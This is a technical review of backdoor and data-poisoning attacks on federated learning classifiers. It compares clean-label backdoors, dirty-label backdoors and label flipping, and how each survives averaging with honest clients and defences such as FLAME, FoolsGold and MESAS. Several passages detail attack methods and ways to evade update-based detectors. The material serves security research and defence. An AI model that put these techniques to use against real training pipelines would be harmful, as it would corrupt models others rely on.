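Researchers disagree mainly about what a malicious party would know. Zhao and colleagues argue that the label holder need not disclose the task, the number of classes or their meaning, and conclude that no existing attack is feasible without any of this information. Naseri and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to collect a few labelled examples, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that a financial company could ask customers about their loans. Each assumption is plausible in some partnerships, since a company that helps a bank assess loans may know exactly what the model predicts, while a general data supplier may not. A label holder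 can make an attack harder by withholding the task and the class probabilities.

Hiding information in the gradients is less dependable. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that estimates labels without using information from the server. Noise disrupted earlier attacks that relied on the server's gradients, but reduced this attack's success only slightly. On some datasets, the attack could also succeed when its label estimates were fairly inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues found that a different attack was more sensitive to label quality. Its success could fall by more than 25% when they reduced label quality by 20%.

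### Training without labels

In federated self-supervised learning, clients train on unlabelled data. A common method makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains a network called an encoder to give them similar embeddings. Someone can later add a small classifier to the encoder and train only that classifier on a few labelled examples.

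*IPBA* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) planted a backdoor in such an encoder. The malicious client uses a faint trigger that differs for each image. It trains its local encoder to give triggered images embeddings similar to that of a target-class image, while keeping the embeddings of clean images close to their original values. A classifier built on the shared encoder therefore tends to assign triggered images to the target class, even if its own training data are clean and correctly labelled.

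The triggers also have to differ from the ordinary image changes used in training, or the encoder may learn to ignore them as it ignores a change in colour. Wang and colleagues added a term to the trigger's training objective to keep it distinct from those changes. Removing that term reduced attack success from 99.94% to 42.32% in one test. Removing the term that aligned triggered images with the target class reduced attack success to 9.68%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes.

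The experiments used five clients, one of them malicious, and a poisoning rate of 1%. Across nine combinations of datasets for training the encoder and the classifier, the attack success rate ranged from 92.83% to 99.94%. The rate for an earlier attack designed for federated self-supervised learning was between 41.97% and 70.21%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 4.2 percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model, and sometimes rose. Neural Cleanse and three other defences failed to expose the backdoor, but these methods examine the trained model or its inputs, not the clients' updates.

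"Clean-label" applies to this attack only loosely. The malicious client has no labels, and someone else supplies the labels that later connect the encoder's output to named classes. The client also changes its training objective, so the attack is model poisoning as well as data poisoning. BASSL, an earlier centralised attack that Wang and colleagues mention, is closer to a clean-label backdoor because it adds triggers to images that belong to the target class.

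Semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled samples, falls between these cases. If the training program assigns temporary labels to a client's unlabelled images, an attacker who can alter only those images can influence the labels only through them. Any wrong temporary label would then come from the model, and the sample would no longer be clean-label by Turner and colleagues' definition. A client that also controls the training program could replace the temporary labels directly, so Goldblum and colleagues' objection would apply again.

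## Do clean-label attacks survive averaging with honest clients?

A clean-label backdoor that works in a malicious client's local model may not carry over to the shared model. The server averages that client's update with those of honest clients, which weakens the backdoor, and later rounds of honest training can erase what remains. Most clean-label attacks also need samples of the target class, and each client may hold only a few. Published tests show that correctly labelled samples can change a shared model's predictions, but mainly in small federations where the attacker has a large share of each round.

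### Dilution

If malicious clients hold a share $q$ of the weight in a round, federated averaging changes the shared model by

$$q\,\Delta_{\text{mal}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{hon}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{mal}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{hon}}$ are the average updates of the malicious and honest clients. The effect on predictions is less gradual than this formula suggests, because a classifier outputs whichever class has the highest score.

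Suppose the shared model scores "aeroplane" 6 points above "bird" on an aeroplane photo with a trigger (the numbers here are illustrative). A malicious client trains until its local model scores "bird" 4 points above "aeroplane", a change of 10 points. If it is one of ten equally weighted clients, the honest updates don't change this gap, and scores respond roughly linearly to the parameters, then averaging shrinks the shared model's gap by only about 1 point, from 6 to 5. The backdoor works in the local model, but the shared model still classifies the photo as an aeroplane.

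The attacker can try again in the next round. Local training now changes the gap by 9 points, of which 0.9 reach the shared model. After $t$ consecutive rounds, the lead of "aeroplane" is

$$-4 + 10 \times 0.9^t$$

and it first falls below zero in the ninth round. With nine malicious clients among 20, a single round would shrink the gap by 4.5 points. Some photos start with a smaller gap than others, so a backdoor can emerge from averaging working on part of the test set.

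Honest clients counteract label flipping more directly than they counteract a backdoor. They have correctly labelled images of the source class, and training on these images pushes against the flipped labels. They have no images with the trigger, so their training affects the backdoor only through the parameters that the backdoor shares with ordinary classification. This is true whether or not the attacker's images are labelled correctly.

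### A comparison within one federation

Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, directly compared a clean-label backdoor, a dirty-label backdoor and label flipping. Nine of their 20 clients were malicious, and every client held 256 CIFAR-10 images from each of the ten classes. The shared model had already gone through 50 honest rounds and classified 63% of test images correctly. Krauß and Dmitrienko then measured the effect of one poisoned round in which all 20 clients took part.

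The trigger was a small square in the upper left corner, a sixteenth of the image's width. In the dirty-label version, the attackers put it on 10% of their data and changed the labels. In the clean-label version, they put the same square only on target-class images. They did not distort these images first, so this was the simple attack Turner and colleagues found weak in centralised training. A third attack, also dirty-label, spread a faint noise pattern over the whole image.

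| Attack | Success in the malicious clients' own models (average) | Success after averaging only the malicious models | Success after averaging all 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, wrong labels | 85.13% | 83.00% | 42.94% |
| Square, correct labels | 75.49% | 81.75% | 38.92% |
| Noise pattern, wrong labels | 97.28% | 99.84% | 3.58% |
| Label flipping | 74.15% | 71.20% | 49.20% |

Averaging with honest clients roughly halved the success of the square trigger, whether the labels were correct or flipped. The noise trigger worked almost perfectly in the local models but had almost no effect in the shared one. An attack's success in a client's own model is therefore a poor predictor of its success after averaging, and the choice of trigger can matter more than whether the labels are correct.

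The clean-label attack reached this similar result with a poisoning rate of 0.5, against 0.1 for the dirty-label square. At 0.1, the clean-label backdoor succeeded on only 11.85% of triggered images, which led Krauß and Dmitrienko to call the attack poorly suited to federated learning. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise observes that clean-label backdoors generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. The description of the attack does not make clear what the 0.5 is a fraction of. Target-class images made up only a tenth of each client's data, so the attackers could not have poisoned half of all their samples without repeating images. The rate may instead refer to the target class alone.

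None of the three main attacks reached 60%, the level at which Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as successful, even though 45% of the clients were malicious. Attackers can counter dilution. When they mislabeled 30% of their data instead of 10%, the square trigger's success rate rose from 42.94% to 61.96%. It reached 75.81% when they also scaled their updates to the typical size of honest ones. The researchers did not report the same tests for the clean-label version.

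Label flipping survived plain averaging best, but it damaged the model more visibly. Main-task accuracy after the round was 57.09%, compared with 64.20% for the clean-label backdoor and 63.57% when only honest clients took part. The order also changed when the server replaced averaging with another rule:

| Rule | Square, wrong labels | Square, correct labels | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 42.94% | 38.92% | 49.20% |
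| Coordinate-wise median | 44.60% | 25.66% | 5.60% |
| Krum | 83.53% | 75.65% | 1.30% |
| MultiKrum | 83.05% | 82.38% | 0.40% |
| FoolsGold | 1.85% | 1.85% | 0.20% |

Krum and MultiKrum nearly eliminated label flipping but doubled the clean-label backdoor's success rate. Both rules discard some updates, and if they discard honest ones, the malicious updates are diluted less. The backdoor's 82.38% success rate under MultiKrum is close to the 81.75% from averaging the malicious models alone, which suggests that MultiKrum kept mostly malicious updates.

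The Krum figures depend partly on luck, because Krum keeps only one client's update. Krauß and Dmitrienko note that slight changes could have led it to pick an honest client in the dirty-label test. In the same test, attack success under Krum fell to 3.98% when the attackers scaled their updates. The comparison covers one round, one dataset and an unusually high share of attackers, and it omits the distortions that make Turner and colleagues' attack effective. These limits make it weak evidence about how the best clean-label attack compares with label flipping, though it is still good evidence that a clean-label backdoor can survive averaging.

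Other studies provide less evidence on this question. Sagduyu and colleagues, studying vehicle messages, found that attack success rose considerably as more clients were poisoned, while accuracy on clean messages stayed nearly constant. A label-preserving attack can therefore grow stronger through averaging when enough clients carry it. The clean-label backdoor of Naseri and colleagues targets vertical federated learning, so it does not test averaging.

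### Forgetting

A backdoor that reaches the shared model can still fade. Honest clients keep updating the parameters on their own data, and this training does not reinforce the response to the trigger. Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on data that doesn't require it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes an attack in which a single client boosts its learning rate but has to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor. Krauß and Dmitrienko, citing earlier work, write that backdoors planted early in training do not persist. Label flipping is no more durable. Tolpegin and colleagues found that their models recovered soon after the malicious clients left.

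Forgetting and dilution reinforce each other when the server selects the attacker only occasionally. In the earlier example, nine rounds of attack were enough if honest training left the gap alone. Suppose instead that the attacker takes part in one round out of ten, and that each of the nine honest rounds in between restores 5% of the lost gap. Only $0.95^9$, or about 63%, of the attacker's progress then remains when it returns. If $L$ is the number of points lost immediately after an attack, the process settles where

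$$L = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.63\,L$$

which gives $L \approx 2.3$. The lead of "aeroplane" never falls below about 3.7 points, so the backdoor never works on this photo, however long training lasts. Without forgetting, the same attacker would succeed at its ninth appearance.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, tests single-shot attacks separately from multi-shot attacks, which continue over several rounds. In the multi-shot attacks, malicious clients poisoned a low proportion of their data, so their updates differed only subtly from the expected updates. Neither the median nor trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, stopped these attacks effectively. The effects of many small malicious updates can therefore accumulate if the attacker returns before further training erases the backdoor, whereas a single large update would stand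 out.

Krauß and Dmitrienko's clean-label result covers only one round, so it doesn't show how quickly a shared model forgets such a backdoor. Clean-label backdoors might be easier to forget, because the image already matches its label and the model may learn only a weak association with the trigger. A fair test would start with clean-label and dirty-label backdoors that have the same success rate, then remove the attackers and compare how quickly each backdoor fades.

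### How many target-class images does a client have?

In centralised training, an attacker can poison images from anywhere in a class, but a federated client normally has only its own share of that class. If 50,000 images in ten equal classes are spread evenly over 100 clients, as in McMahan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, each client holds 500 images, of which 50 belong to the target class. A clean-label attacker who follows the usual method can poison only those 50, while a dirty-label attacker can put the trigger on the other 450 and relabel them.

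Turner and colleagues needed about 300 target-class images when they used faint triggers and data augmentation. Supplying that many would take six malicious clients, whereas one client has enough images for 300 dirty-label samples. Their more visible version used 75 images, which would take only two clients. Narcissus and Checkerboard used 25 and 20 images, so one client would have enough for either attack.

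These client counts are arithmetic, not experimental results, and the centralised thresholds may not transfer. They transfer most directly if all 100 clients take part in every round and each computes one gradient on all its data. If $g_k$ is client $k$'s average gradient and $\ell_i$ the loss on sample $i$, then

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_i$$

The right-hand side is the gradient over the pooled dataset, so the 300 poisoned images, which make up 0.6% of the data, have the same weight as in centralised training.

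Real federations differ from this in ways that can help or hurt the attacker. If the server selects ten of the 100 clients at random, about 52% of rounds include none of the six malicious ones, and the backdoor can fade during those rounds. Clients also usually make several passes over their data between rounds, and the later passes add less to the update as the gradients on the poisoned images shrink.

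A malicious client, however, can get around the limit of 50. It can repeat its target-class images, collect more from elsewhere or leave out its remaining data. If the server weights clients by sample count, the client could also overstate its count. Krauß and Dmitrienko's server gives every client equal weight to prevent this, but then a client that trains only on 50 poisoned images counts as much as an honest client with 500 images. The supply limit is therefore strictest for an attacker who controls only some of a client's data, such as an outsider whose images an honest client collects.

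Non-IID data spread target-class images unevenly across clients. If every client holds two classes in equal parts, a client with the target class has 250 images of it, and two such clients could supply 300. A client with none would have to obtain some before it could poison them, but it could still relabel its other images. An attacker who can choose which clients to compromise would look for those with many target-class images.

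Uneven data also change how well a backdoor survives averaging. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested their wrong-label square in two non-IID settings:

| Clients' data | Poisoned share of malicious clients' data | Success after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 10% | 42.94% |
| Random mixture of classes for each client | 10% | 77.37% |
| IID | 30% | 61.96% |
| Each client's data weighted towards one class | 30% | 57.68% |

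The random mixtures made the attack much easier, while weighting each client's data towards one class made it slightly harder. Neither result comes from an attack with correct labels, and the success of a clean-label attack would also depend on how many target-class images the attacker's clients received.

### Poisoning near convergence

*Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, reports the strongest result for correctly labelled samples in ordinary federated averaging. (This is not the Yang group that developed Checkerboard.) In the attack, a single malicious client that cannot mislabel images tries to make the shared model misclassify one chosen test image, for example a particular cat as a dog.

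The attack has three parts:

1. The client waits until training has nearly converged. In a run of 100 rounds, the loss fell rapidly until about round 20 and was almost flat from round 80, when the attack began.
2. It takes training images that already carry the wanted label, here dogs, and alters them by gradient matching, as Geiping and colleagues did, changing each pixel value by at most 16. It crops and flips the images during this process so that the changes survive data augmentation.
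3. It trains on the poisoned and clean images together, with a penalty for moving far from the shared model.

The objective for the last part combines classification and distance:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the update closer to the shared model but limits the attack more. The client changes its training objective, so this is model poisoning as well as data poisoning. An outsider who only supplied images to an honest client could not add the penalty.

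Yang and colleagues argue that honest updates largely cancel one another near convergence, so they counteract the malicious update less. A late start also leaves fewer rounds in which the model could forget the backdoor. Both explanations are plausible, but none of the four experiments they list compares a late start with an early one. The attacker also takes part until training ends, so the results do not show how long the effect would last if the attacker stopped.

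The experiments used ten clients with IID data, of which the server selected five at random in each round. Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with ten different target images and report complete success. They compared it with Shafahi and colleagues' feature-collision attack, Poison Frogs:

| Share of images poisoned | Rounds, gradient matching | Success, gradient matching | Rounds, Poison Frogs | Success, Poison Frogs |
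|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100% | 200 | 33% |
| 10% | 200 | 100% | 300 | 2% |
| 5% | 250 | 100% | 400 | 2% |
| 1% | 800 | 100% | 500 | 2% |

Main-task accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 95%. The poisoned share is apparently a percentage of the malicious client's target-class images, although the paper also refers to the client's local data in general. With CIFAR-10 divided among ten clients, 1% of the target-class images would be five images, while 1% of all local data would be 50.

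Poisoning only a few images required much longer training. At the 1% rate, the attack needed 800 rounds, with eight times as many rounds and twice as many local passes per round as when the client poisoned everything. An operator who stops training when the loss levels off would not give the attacker that much time.

The small federation also favours the attacker. The malicious client takes part in half of the rounds and contributes a fifth of the average when it does, so its weight over all rounds is about 10%. In a federation of 100 clients with ten per round, one malicious client would have a weight of about 1%, and the model would usually go through several rounds with only honest clients before the malicious client took part again.

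The reported success rates of 33% and 2% cannot be simple counts over ten target images, because those would be multiples of 10%. The paper also describes success as the model's confidence in the label the attacker wants, which may be what these figures measure. If so, the reported 100% might also measure confidence rather than the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

The evidence that the images look unaltered is inconsistent. The abstract reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 60 decibels and a structural similarity of about 0.93, while the results table gives values between 0.6 and 0.9 for both measures. A ratio of 60 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 0.26 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which would be remarkably small for an attack allowed to change pixels by up to 16.

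Yang and colleagues also claim that the attack bypasses Krum and other robust aggregation rules, but their table for this claim does not support it. The table largely repeats the rounds, local passes and success rates from the main results, and its column headings imply a main-task accuracy of 5% or 10%. The claim may still be true, since the distance penalty should make the update less of an outlier.

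This attack has no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. The result suggests that subtle changes to correctly labelled examples can survive averaging if the attacker has enough influence and time. It does not show that a clean-label backdoor would survive equally well.

### Recent attacks that change the labels

An attacker who controls a client can avoid many of these difficulties by changing labels, and two attacks published in 2026 do this. *Beyond Corner Patches* describes SABLE, a dirty-label backdoor with natural triggers. In one task, malicious clients use image-editing software to add sunglasses to photos of people and relabel all the photos as showing black hair. In another, they add a small blue cap above stop signs and relabel the signs as a different class.

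Two of the eight clients were malicious, all eight took part in every round, and their data were non-IID. In the hair-colour task, each malicious client made 300 triggered images. It could use photos of people with any hair colour, so the supply of black-haired people did not limit the attack. A clean-label version of the attack could use only photos of people who already had black hair.

SABLE adds two main terms to the ordinary training loss. One pushes apart the internal representations of a photo's clean and triggered versions, and the other penalises distance from the shared model. The clients also limit changes to the parameters that matter most for clean data. The backdoor then depends more on parameters that ordinary classification uses less, which might also protect it from later honest training.

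The added terms made little difference under plain averaging. With a ResNet-18 network, SABLE succeeded on 81.3% of triggered faces and a simpler dirty-label attack on 77.2%. Under MultiKrum, the rates were 84.5% and 52.1%, although SABLE's main-task accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% with only honest clients. On traffic signs, the simpler attack already succeeded on 96.6% of triggered images under plain averaging. A quarter of the clients can evidently plant a dirty-label backdoor without the specialised objective, which becomes useful when the server filters updates. The results do not include how often a model without a backdoor assigned the triggered images to the target class, so some of the success might come from the sunglasses or cap itself.

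*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses wrong labels without a trigger. The attacker trains an image generator together with a second network that judges whether an image and its label match. The second network is given real source-class images with the target label as examples of genuine pairs. The generator therefore learns to produce images that look like the source class when given the target label. The malicious clients train on these images with the target label, so the attack is close to label flipping with synthetic inputs.

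The tests covered steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures. The server selected ten of 20 clients per round, and 40% of the clients were malicious. From round 50 of 200, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned samples. On average, the shared model assigned 83.97% of source-class test images to the target class. (The abstract mistakenly gives this number as the improvement over earlier attacks, which was actually between 15.57 and 30.8 points.) Average main-task accuracy fell by 8.87 points, compared with more than 20 for the earlier attacks.

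Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rate to the changed labels, which give the model a strong, clear signal. They argue that clean-label attacks often fail because their altered features are not distinct enough for the model to learn. Their comparison does not test this argument because it included no clean-label attack. The three earlier attacks were label flipping and two forms of model poisoning. They also found that more realistic images did not always help the attacker, as attack success rose and then fell when they trained the generator for longer. They suggest that nearly perfect source-class images with the wrong label amount to ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more strongly with what the shared model learns from honest clients.

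## Are clean-label attacks harder to detect than label flipping?

In the few published tests, correct labels did not reliably hide an attack from a federated server. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* calls dirty-label poisoning, in which it includes label flipping, generally easier to detect than clean-label poisoning because the mismatch between data and labels is more apparent. This is a good argument for a defender who can inspect the training set, but a federated server receives only updates.

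### Looking for wrong labels

Turner and colleagues tested how easily a dataset's owner could find mislabelled images. They planted 100 dirty-label backdoor images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images. They then used this classifier to calculate the loss on every image in the poisoned set and inspected those with the highest loss. An aeroplane labelled "bird" should rank high, because the classifier gives "bird" a low probability. The top 300 images included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would contain fewer than one on average.

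Removing those 20 mislabelled images would probably not stop the attack, since 80 would remain and about 75 are enough for an effective backdoor. But a reviewer who sees the same pattern in the corner of all 20 knows that someone has tampered with the data, and can search for the pattern. The ranking should also expose some flipped labels, since they produce the same mismatch, but they have no pattern to search for.

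Correct labels help poisoned images get past the reviewer more than they help them avoid a high ranking. Turner and colleagues' clean-label images are made hard to classify, and perturbations that fool one model often fool others, so a trusted classifier might well give these images a high loss. The reviewer would then see a slightly distorted bird labelled "bird" and keep it. The ranking test used only mislabelled images, so it does not show how many clean-label images would reach the reviewer.

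Without a trusted classifier, the owner could instead look for images with a low loss, because the loss on poisoned images is low once a model has learned the trigger. Lyu and colleagues describe a defence based on the observation that models learn backdoored data much faster than clean data. The stronger the attack, the faster the model learns the backdoored data. An unusually early fall in loss can therefore reveal a poisoned sample even if its label is correct.

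### Looking inside the network

Other methods look for the trigger's effect on activations, the numbers that an intermediate layer produces for each training image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, examine the activations of one class at a time and look for a small group that differs from the rest. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a paper on medical images, gives the score for image $i$ in class $c$ as

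$$s_i = \langle \tilde{a}_i, v_c \rangle^2$$

where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the image's activations minus the class average, and $v_c$ is the direction in which the activations of that class vary most. Suppose that 95 clean images lie at 0 along this direction and five poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25.

Tran and colleagues assume that a poisoned class contains many correctly labelled inputs and a few mislabelled ones. They expect training to separate the two groups, because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images are also correctly labelled, so they may not form a distinct group.

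Saha and colleagues ran this defence against their hidden-trigger attack, in which the training images do not show the patch at all. They told the defence which class contained the poison and let it flag 135 of that class's 900 images, though only 100 were poisoned. It caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair. Flagging 135 images at random would catch about 15, so by this measure the poisoned images were usually more typical of the class than the clean ones. A clean-label attack that adds a visible pattern to every poisoned image might be easier to find this way.

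Activation clustering reduces the activations of each class to a few dimensions and divides the images into two groups. It returns two groups even for a clean class, which causes false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* therefore adds a threshold for accepting the split, and flags an image only if clustering marks it as suspicious and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. This can reduce false alarms, but it cannot find a poisoned image that either method misses.

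Some clean-label samples are easy to find by comparing their labels with those of similar samples. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes deep k-NN, which checks each image's label against those of its nearest neighbours in the network's representation. On CIFAR-10, it detected over 99% of the poisoned images from two clean-label attacks without triggers. One of these was feature collision, which moves a bird image's representation in among those of aeroplanes, so that the label "bird" matches the picture but differs from the neighbours' labels. Sagduyu and colleagues use the same kind of mismatch, along with other evidence such as repeated patterns, to find poisoned vehicle messages.

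All these methods need the training samples, which a federated server does not have. An honest client can use them to check data it collected from outsiders, but a malicious client would skip the check. The server cannot use them to catch flipped labels either, so correct labels do not help a malicious client evade these methods.

### What a correctly labelled sample adds to the update

The output-layer gradient that helps detect flipped labels can also show when a clean-label sample should stand out. The table gives the factor $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$ for each output row, using illustrative probabilities. It compares the earlier example of an aeroplane relabelled as a bird with two clean-label birds.

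| Training image, all labelled "bird" | Predicted aeroplane, bird, other | Aeroplane row | Bird row | Other row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane with a flipped label | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.90 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Ordinary bird with a trigger | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Bird perturbed to look like an aeroplane, with a trigger | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.70 | −0.80 | +0.10 |

The signs are the same in all three rows because the label is the same. The sizes differ. An ordinary bird with a trigger produces factors as small as those of an honest bird, which makes it quiet but also teaches the model little. The same factors affect every layer, since the gradient for any parameter $\theta$ is

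$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y])\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. An easy sample therefore hardly changes any parameter, in the output layer or elsewhere.

The perturbed bird's factor in the bird row is eight times the ordinary bird's and 84% of the flipped aeroplane's. Making the sample harder to classify strengthens the attack, but also makes its gradient more like that of a flipped label.

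Under perfect feature collision, a bird image would have the same feature vector as an aeroplane image and receive the same predictions. With its correct label, "bird", it would therefore produce the same output-layer gradient as an aeroplane image mislabelled "bird". Gradient matching, the method behind Souri and colleagues' attack, extends this resemblance to the whole network. A reviewer would see correct labels even though the update sent to the server was designed to resemble one from a dirty-label attack.

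### From one sample to a client's update

A client's update combines the effects of all its samples. Suppose that a client holds 50 aeroplanes and 50 birds, and that the shared model classifies the unaltered ones with 90% confidence. Adding up the sizes of the factors at the first training step gives:

| Client's data | Aeroplane row | Bird row |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Trigger on all 50 birds, no perturbation | 7.5 | 7.5 |
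| 10 birds perturbed | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 10 aeroplanes relabelled | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 birds perturbed | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| 50 aeroplanes relabelled | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Detection depends far more on the number of poisoned samples than on whether their labels are correct. A backdoor attacker can succeed with fewer poisoned samples, because unpoisoned images lack the trigger and so do not directly contradict the backdoor. In label flipping, a client that relabels only ten of its 50 aeroplane images still trains on 40 correctly labelled ones, which work against the attack.

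Local training changes these numbers. As the model learns to associate the trigger with "bird", the loss on the perturbed birds falls and their gradients shrink. Flipped labels produce large gradients again in the next round if honest clients have corrected the shared model. But if a backdoor survives averaging, the poisoned birds already have a low loss when the next round starts, so the malicious client's update should look more ordinary. Clean-label backdoors, like backdoors with wrong labels, are therefore probably easiest to detect while the attacker is still planting them.

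The feature vectors also differ. An aeroplane image with a flipped label has the same features as honest clients' aeroplanes, so its gradient in the output layer directly opposes theirs. A bird image with a trigger also has whatever features the network extracts from the trigger, and these push the parameters in directions that honest clients' data may barely use. A defence that checks for opposing gradients could miss this, but one that checks for unusual directions could detect it.

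### Detectors that compare clients

FoolsGold penalises clients whose output-layer updates are too similar. According to Lyu and colleagues, it was designed to stop a single attacker who controls many clients. It doesn't use the labels, and several clients that plant the same trigger for the same target class are likely to send similar updates whether their labels are correct or wrong. An attacker with only one client can avoid the penalty because no other client is sending similar malicious updates. Jebreel and colleagues note that honest clients with similar data can lose influence by mistake.

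FLAME groups clients by the angle between their whole updates and discards updates from outside the majority group. It then shortens unusually long updates and adds noise to the average to weaken any remaining backdoor. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) describes two other defenses. RFLBAT projects updates into a low-dimensional space and separates the malicious ones there, while BackdoorIndicator relies on backdoor samples differing from the model's normal training data.

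Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried these and other defences in their comparison of the two square-trigger backdoors with label flipping, in which nine of 20 clients were malicious. The clean-label attack again has the higher poisoning rate of 0.5, which makes its success without a defence similar to that of the dirty-label attack:

| Defence | Square, wrong labels | Square, correct labels | Label flipping |
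|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.94% | 38.92% | 49.20% |
| Simple clustering of updates | 74.62% | 1.85% | 65.60% |
| FoolsGold | 1.85% | 1.85% | 0.20% |
| FLAME | 79.17% | 77.12% | 2.40% |
| FLTrust | 23.08% | 37.83% | 0.20% |
| Clipping and noise | 60.66% | 40.73% | 30.80% |
| MESAS | 1.85% | 3.71% | 0.20% |
| Honest clients only | 1.85% | 1.85% | 0.20% |

FLAME nearly stopped label flipping but made the backdoor attacks more successful, whether or not the poisoned samples had correct labels. The two backdoor attacks succeeded 77% and 79% of the time under FLAME, close to their success rates when only the malicious updates were averaged, so FLAME probably discarded the updates of many honest clients. Krum and MultiKrum showed the same pattern. The presence of a trigger explains this pattern better than whether the labels are correct.

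The clean-label backdoor was not consistently harder to stop than the dirty-label one. FoolsGold stopped both. FLTrust, which compares client updates with one the server trains on its own clean data, reduced the dirty-label attack's success but barely affected the clean-label one. Simple clustering removed the clean-label attack entirely but made the dirty-label attack more successful.

The results also depend on details of each defence. Simple clustering and FLAME both group updates by the angle between them, but simple clustering caught the clean-label attack and missed label flipping, while FLAME did the opposite. With nine attackers and 11 honest clients, a small change in how the algorithm forms groups can determine which side it treats as the majority. The clean-label version also lacked the perturbation that makes Turner and colleagues' attack effective. According to the gradient arithmetic,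 adding it would strengthen each poisoned image's effect on the update, but the attacker would need fewer poisoned images. The test does not show which of these two changes would affect detection more.

### How MESAS finds a clean-label backdoor

MESAS, short for Metric-Cascades, is Krauß and Dmitrienko's own defence. It measures each client's model in six ways, for the network as a whole and for each layer:

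- the length of the update;
- its angle relative to the shared model;
- the number of parameters that increased;
- the variance of the parameters;
- the largest change in any parameter;
- the smallest change that is not zero.

For each measurement, the server finds the median across clients and tests whether the values above it have the same distribution as those below it. Suppose that 11 honest updates have lengths between 4.8 and 5.2 and nine malicious ones have lengths between 6.9 and 7.1. The median falls among the honest updates, so the values below it are all within 0.4 of it, while most of those above it are nearly 2 away.

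The server applies three statistical tests to these distances, comparing their means, variances and overall distributions. It also looks for values more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a test finds a significant difference, the server divides the clients into two groups by that measurement and discards the smaller group. It repeats this until no test finds a significant difference. Unlike methods that always remove a group, it can therefore keep every client when there is no sign of an attack.

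MESAS detected the clean-label backdoor from the length and angle of the updates, without any information about the data. Label flipping caused extreme deviations in the last layer, as expected from the output-layer gradient.

The server detected the clean-label backdoor, but it also appears to have discarded most of the honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko report a false-negative rate of 81%. They appear to count honest clients as positives, which would mean that the server wrongly discarded nine of the 11. The rate cannot mean that most attackers got through, because the backdoor's success rate was only 3.71%. Krauß and Dmitrienko say the server still averaged only honest models, and blame one unusual honest client combined with the very high share of attackers. An operator who lost nine honest contributions in every round would soon notice the effect on training, especially if those clients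 held rare data.

The server also has to choose how strong the statistical evidence must be. Krauß and Dmitrienko used a significance level of 0.0001 for IID data and 0.03 for non-IID data, where clients held very different mixtures of classes. On the non-IID data, MESAS reduced the dirty-label square attack's success rate from 77.37% to 2.37%, while FoolsGold left it at 76.03% and FLAME at 79.17%. These figures do not cover the clean-label attack, so it is unclear whether MESAS would detect correctly labelled poison as reliably on non-IID data.

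### Better ways to hide than correct labels

A client that controls its own training can remove the trace a detector looks for. To get past FoolsGold, Krauß and Dmitrienko trained an honest model, copied its last layer into the malicious one, and kept that layer fixed so that the other layers had to learn the backdoor. With wrong labels on 30% of the malicious clients' data, the attack succeeded on 63.54% of triggered images, compared with 1.85% without the copied layer. MESAS still reduced the success rate of a similar attack to 1.95%, because it examined the other layers too.

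Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022; not the Zeng group that developed Narcissus), in *Never Too Late*, hid a dirty-label backdoor by spreading it over time. Three of 100 clients alternated between honest and malicious training, and poisoned the shared model in only five rounds. The attack succeeded on about 94% of triggered digits. With IID data, the attackers' models had an average cosine similarity to the shared model of 0.951, compared with 0.978 for honest clients, and the difference was not statistically significant. With non-IID data, the averages were 0.727 and 0.746. A non-significant difference does not prove the models are indistinguishable, and the researchers compared whole models, which can hide a clear difference in a few output rows. Even so, cosine similarity did not expose the attackers in this comparison, although they used wrong labels.

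Label flipping can also escape update-based defences. Liu and colleagues say that changing labels makes a malicious model behave in an obviously abnormal way, but Sameera and colleagues found that several defences missed it in non-IID network-traffic data. Their server selected half of 50 clients in each round, and the attack began after five honest rounds. The table shows the share of source-class samples in the CIC-Darknet2020 dataset that the shared model still classified correctly:

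| Defence | 10% malicious clients | 25% malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 60.2% | 0.2% |
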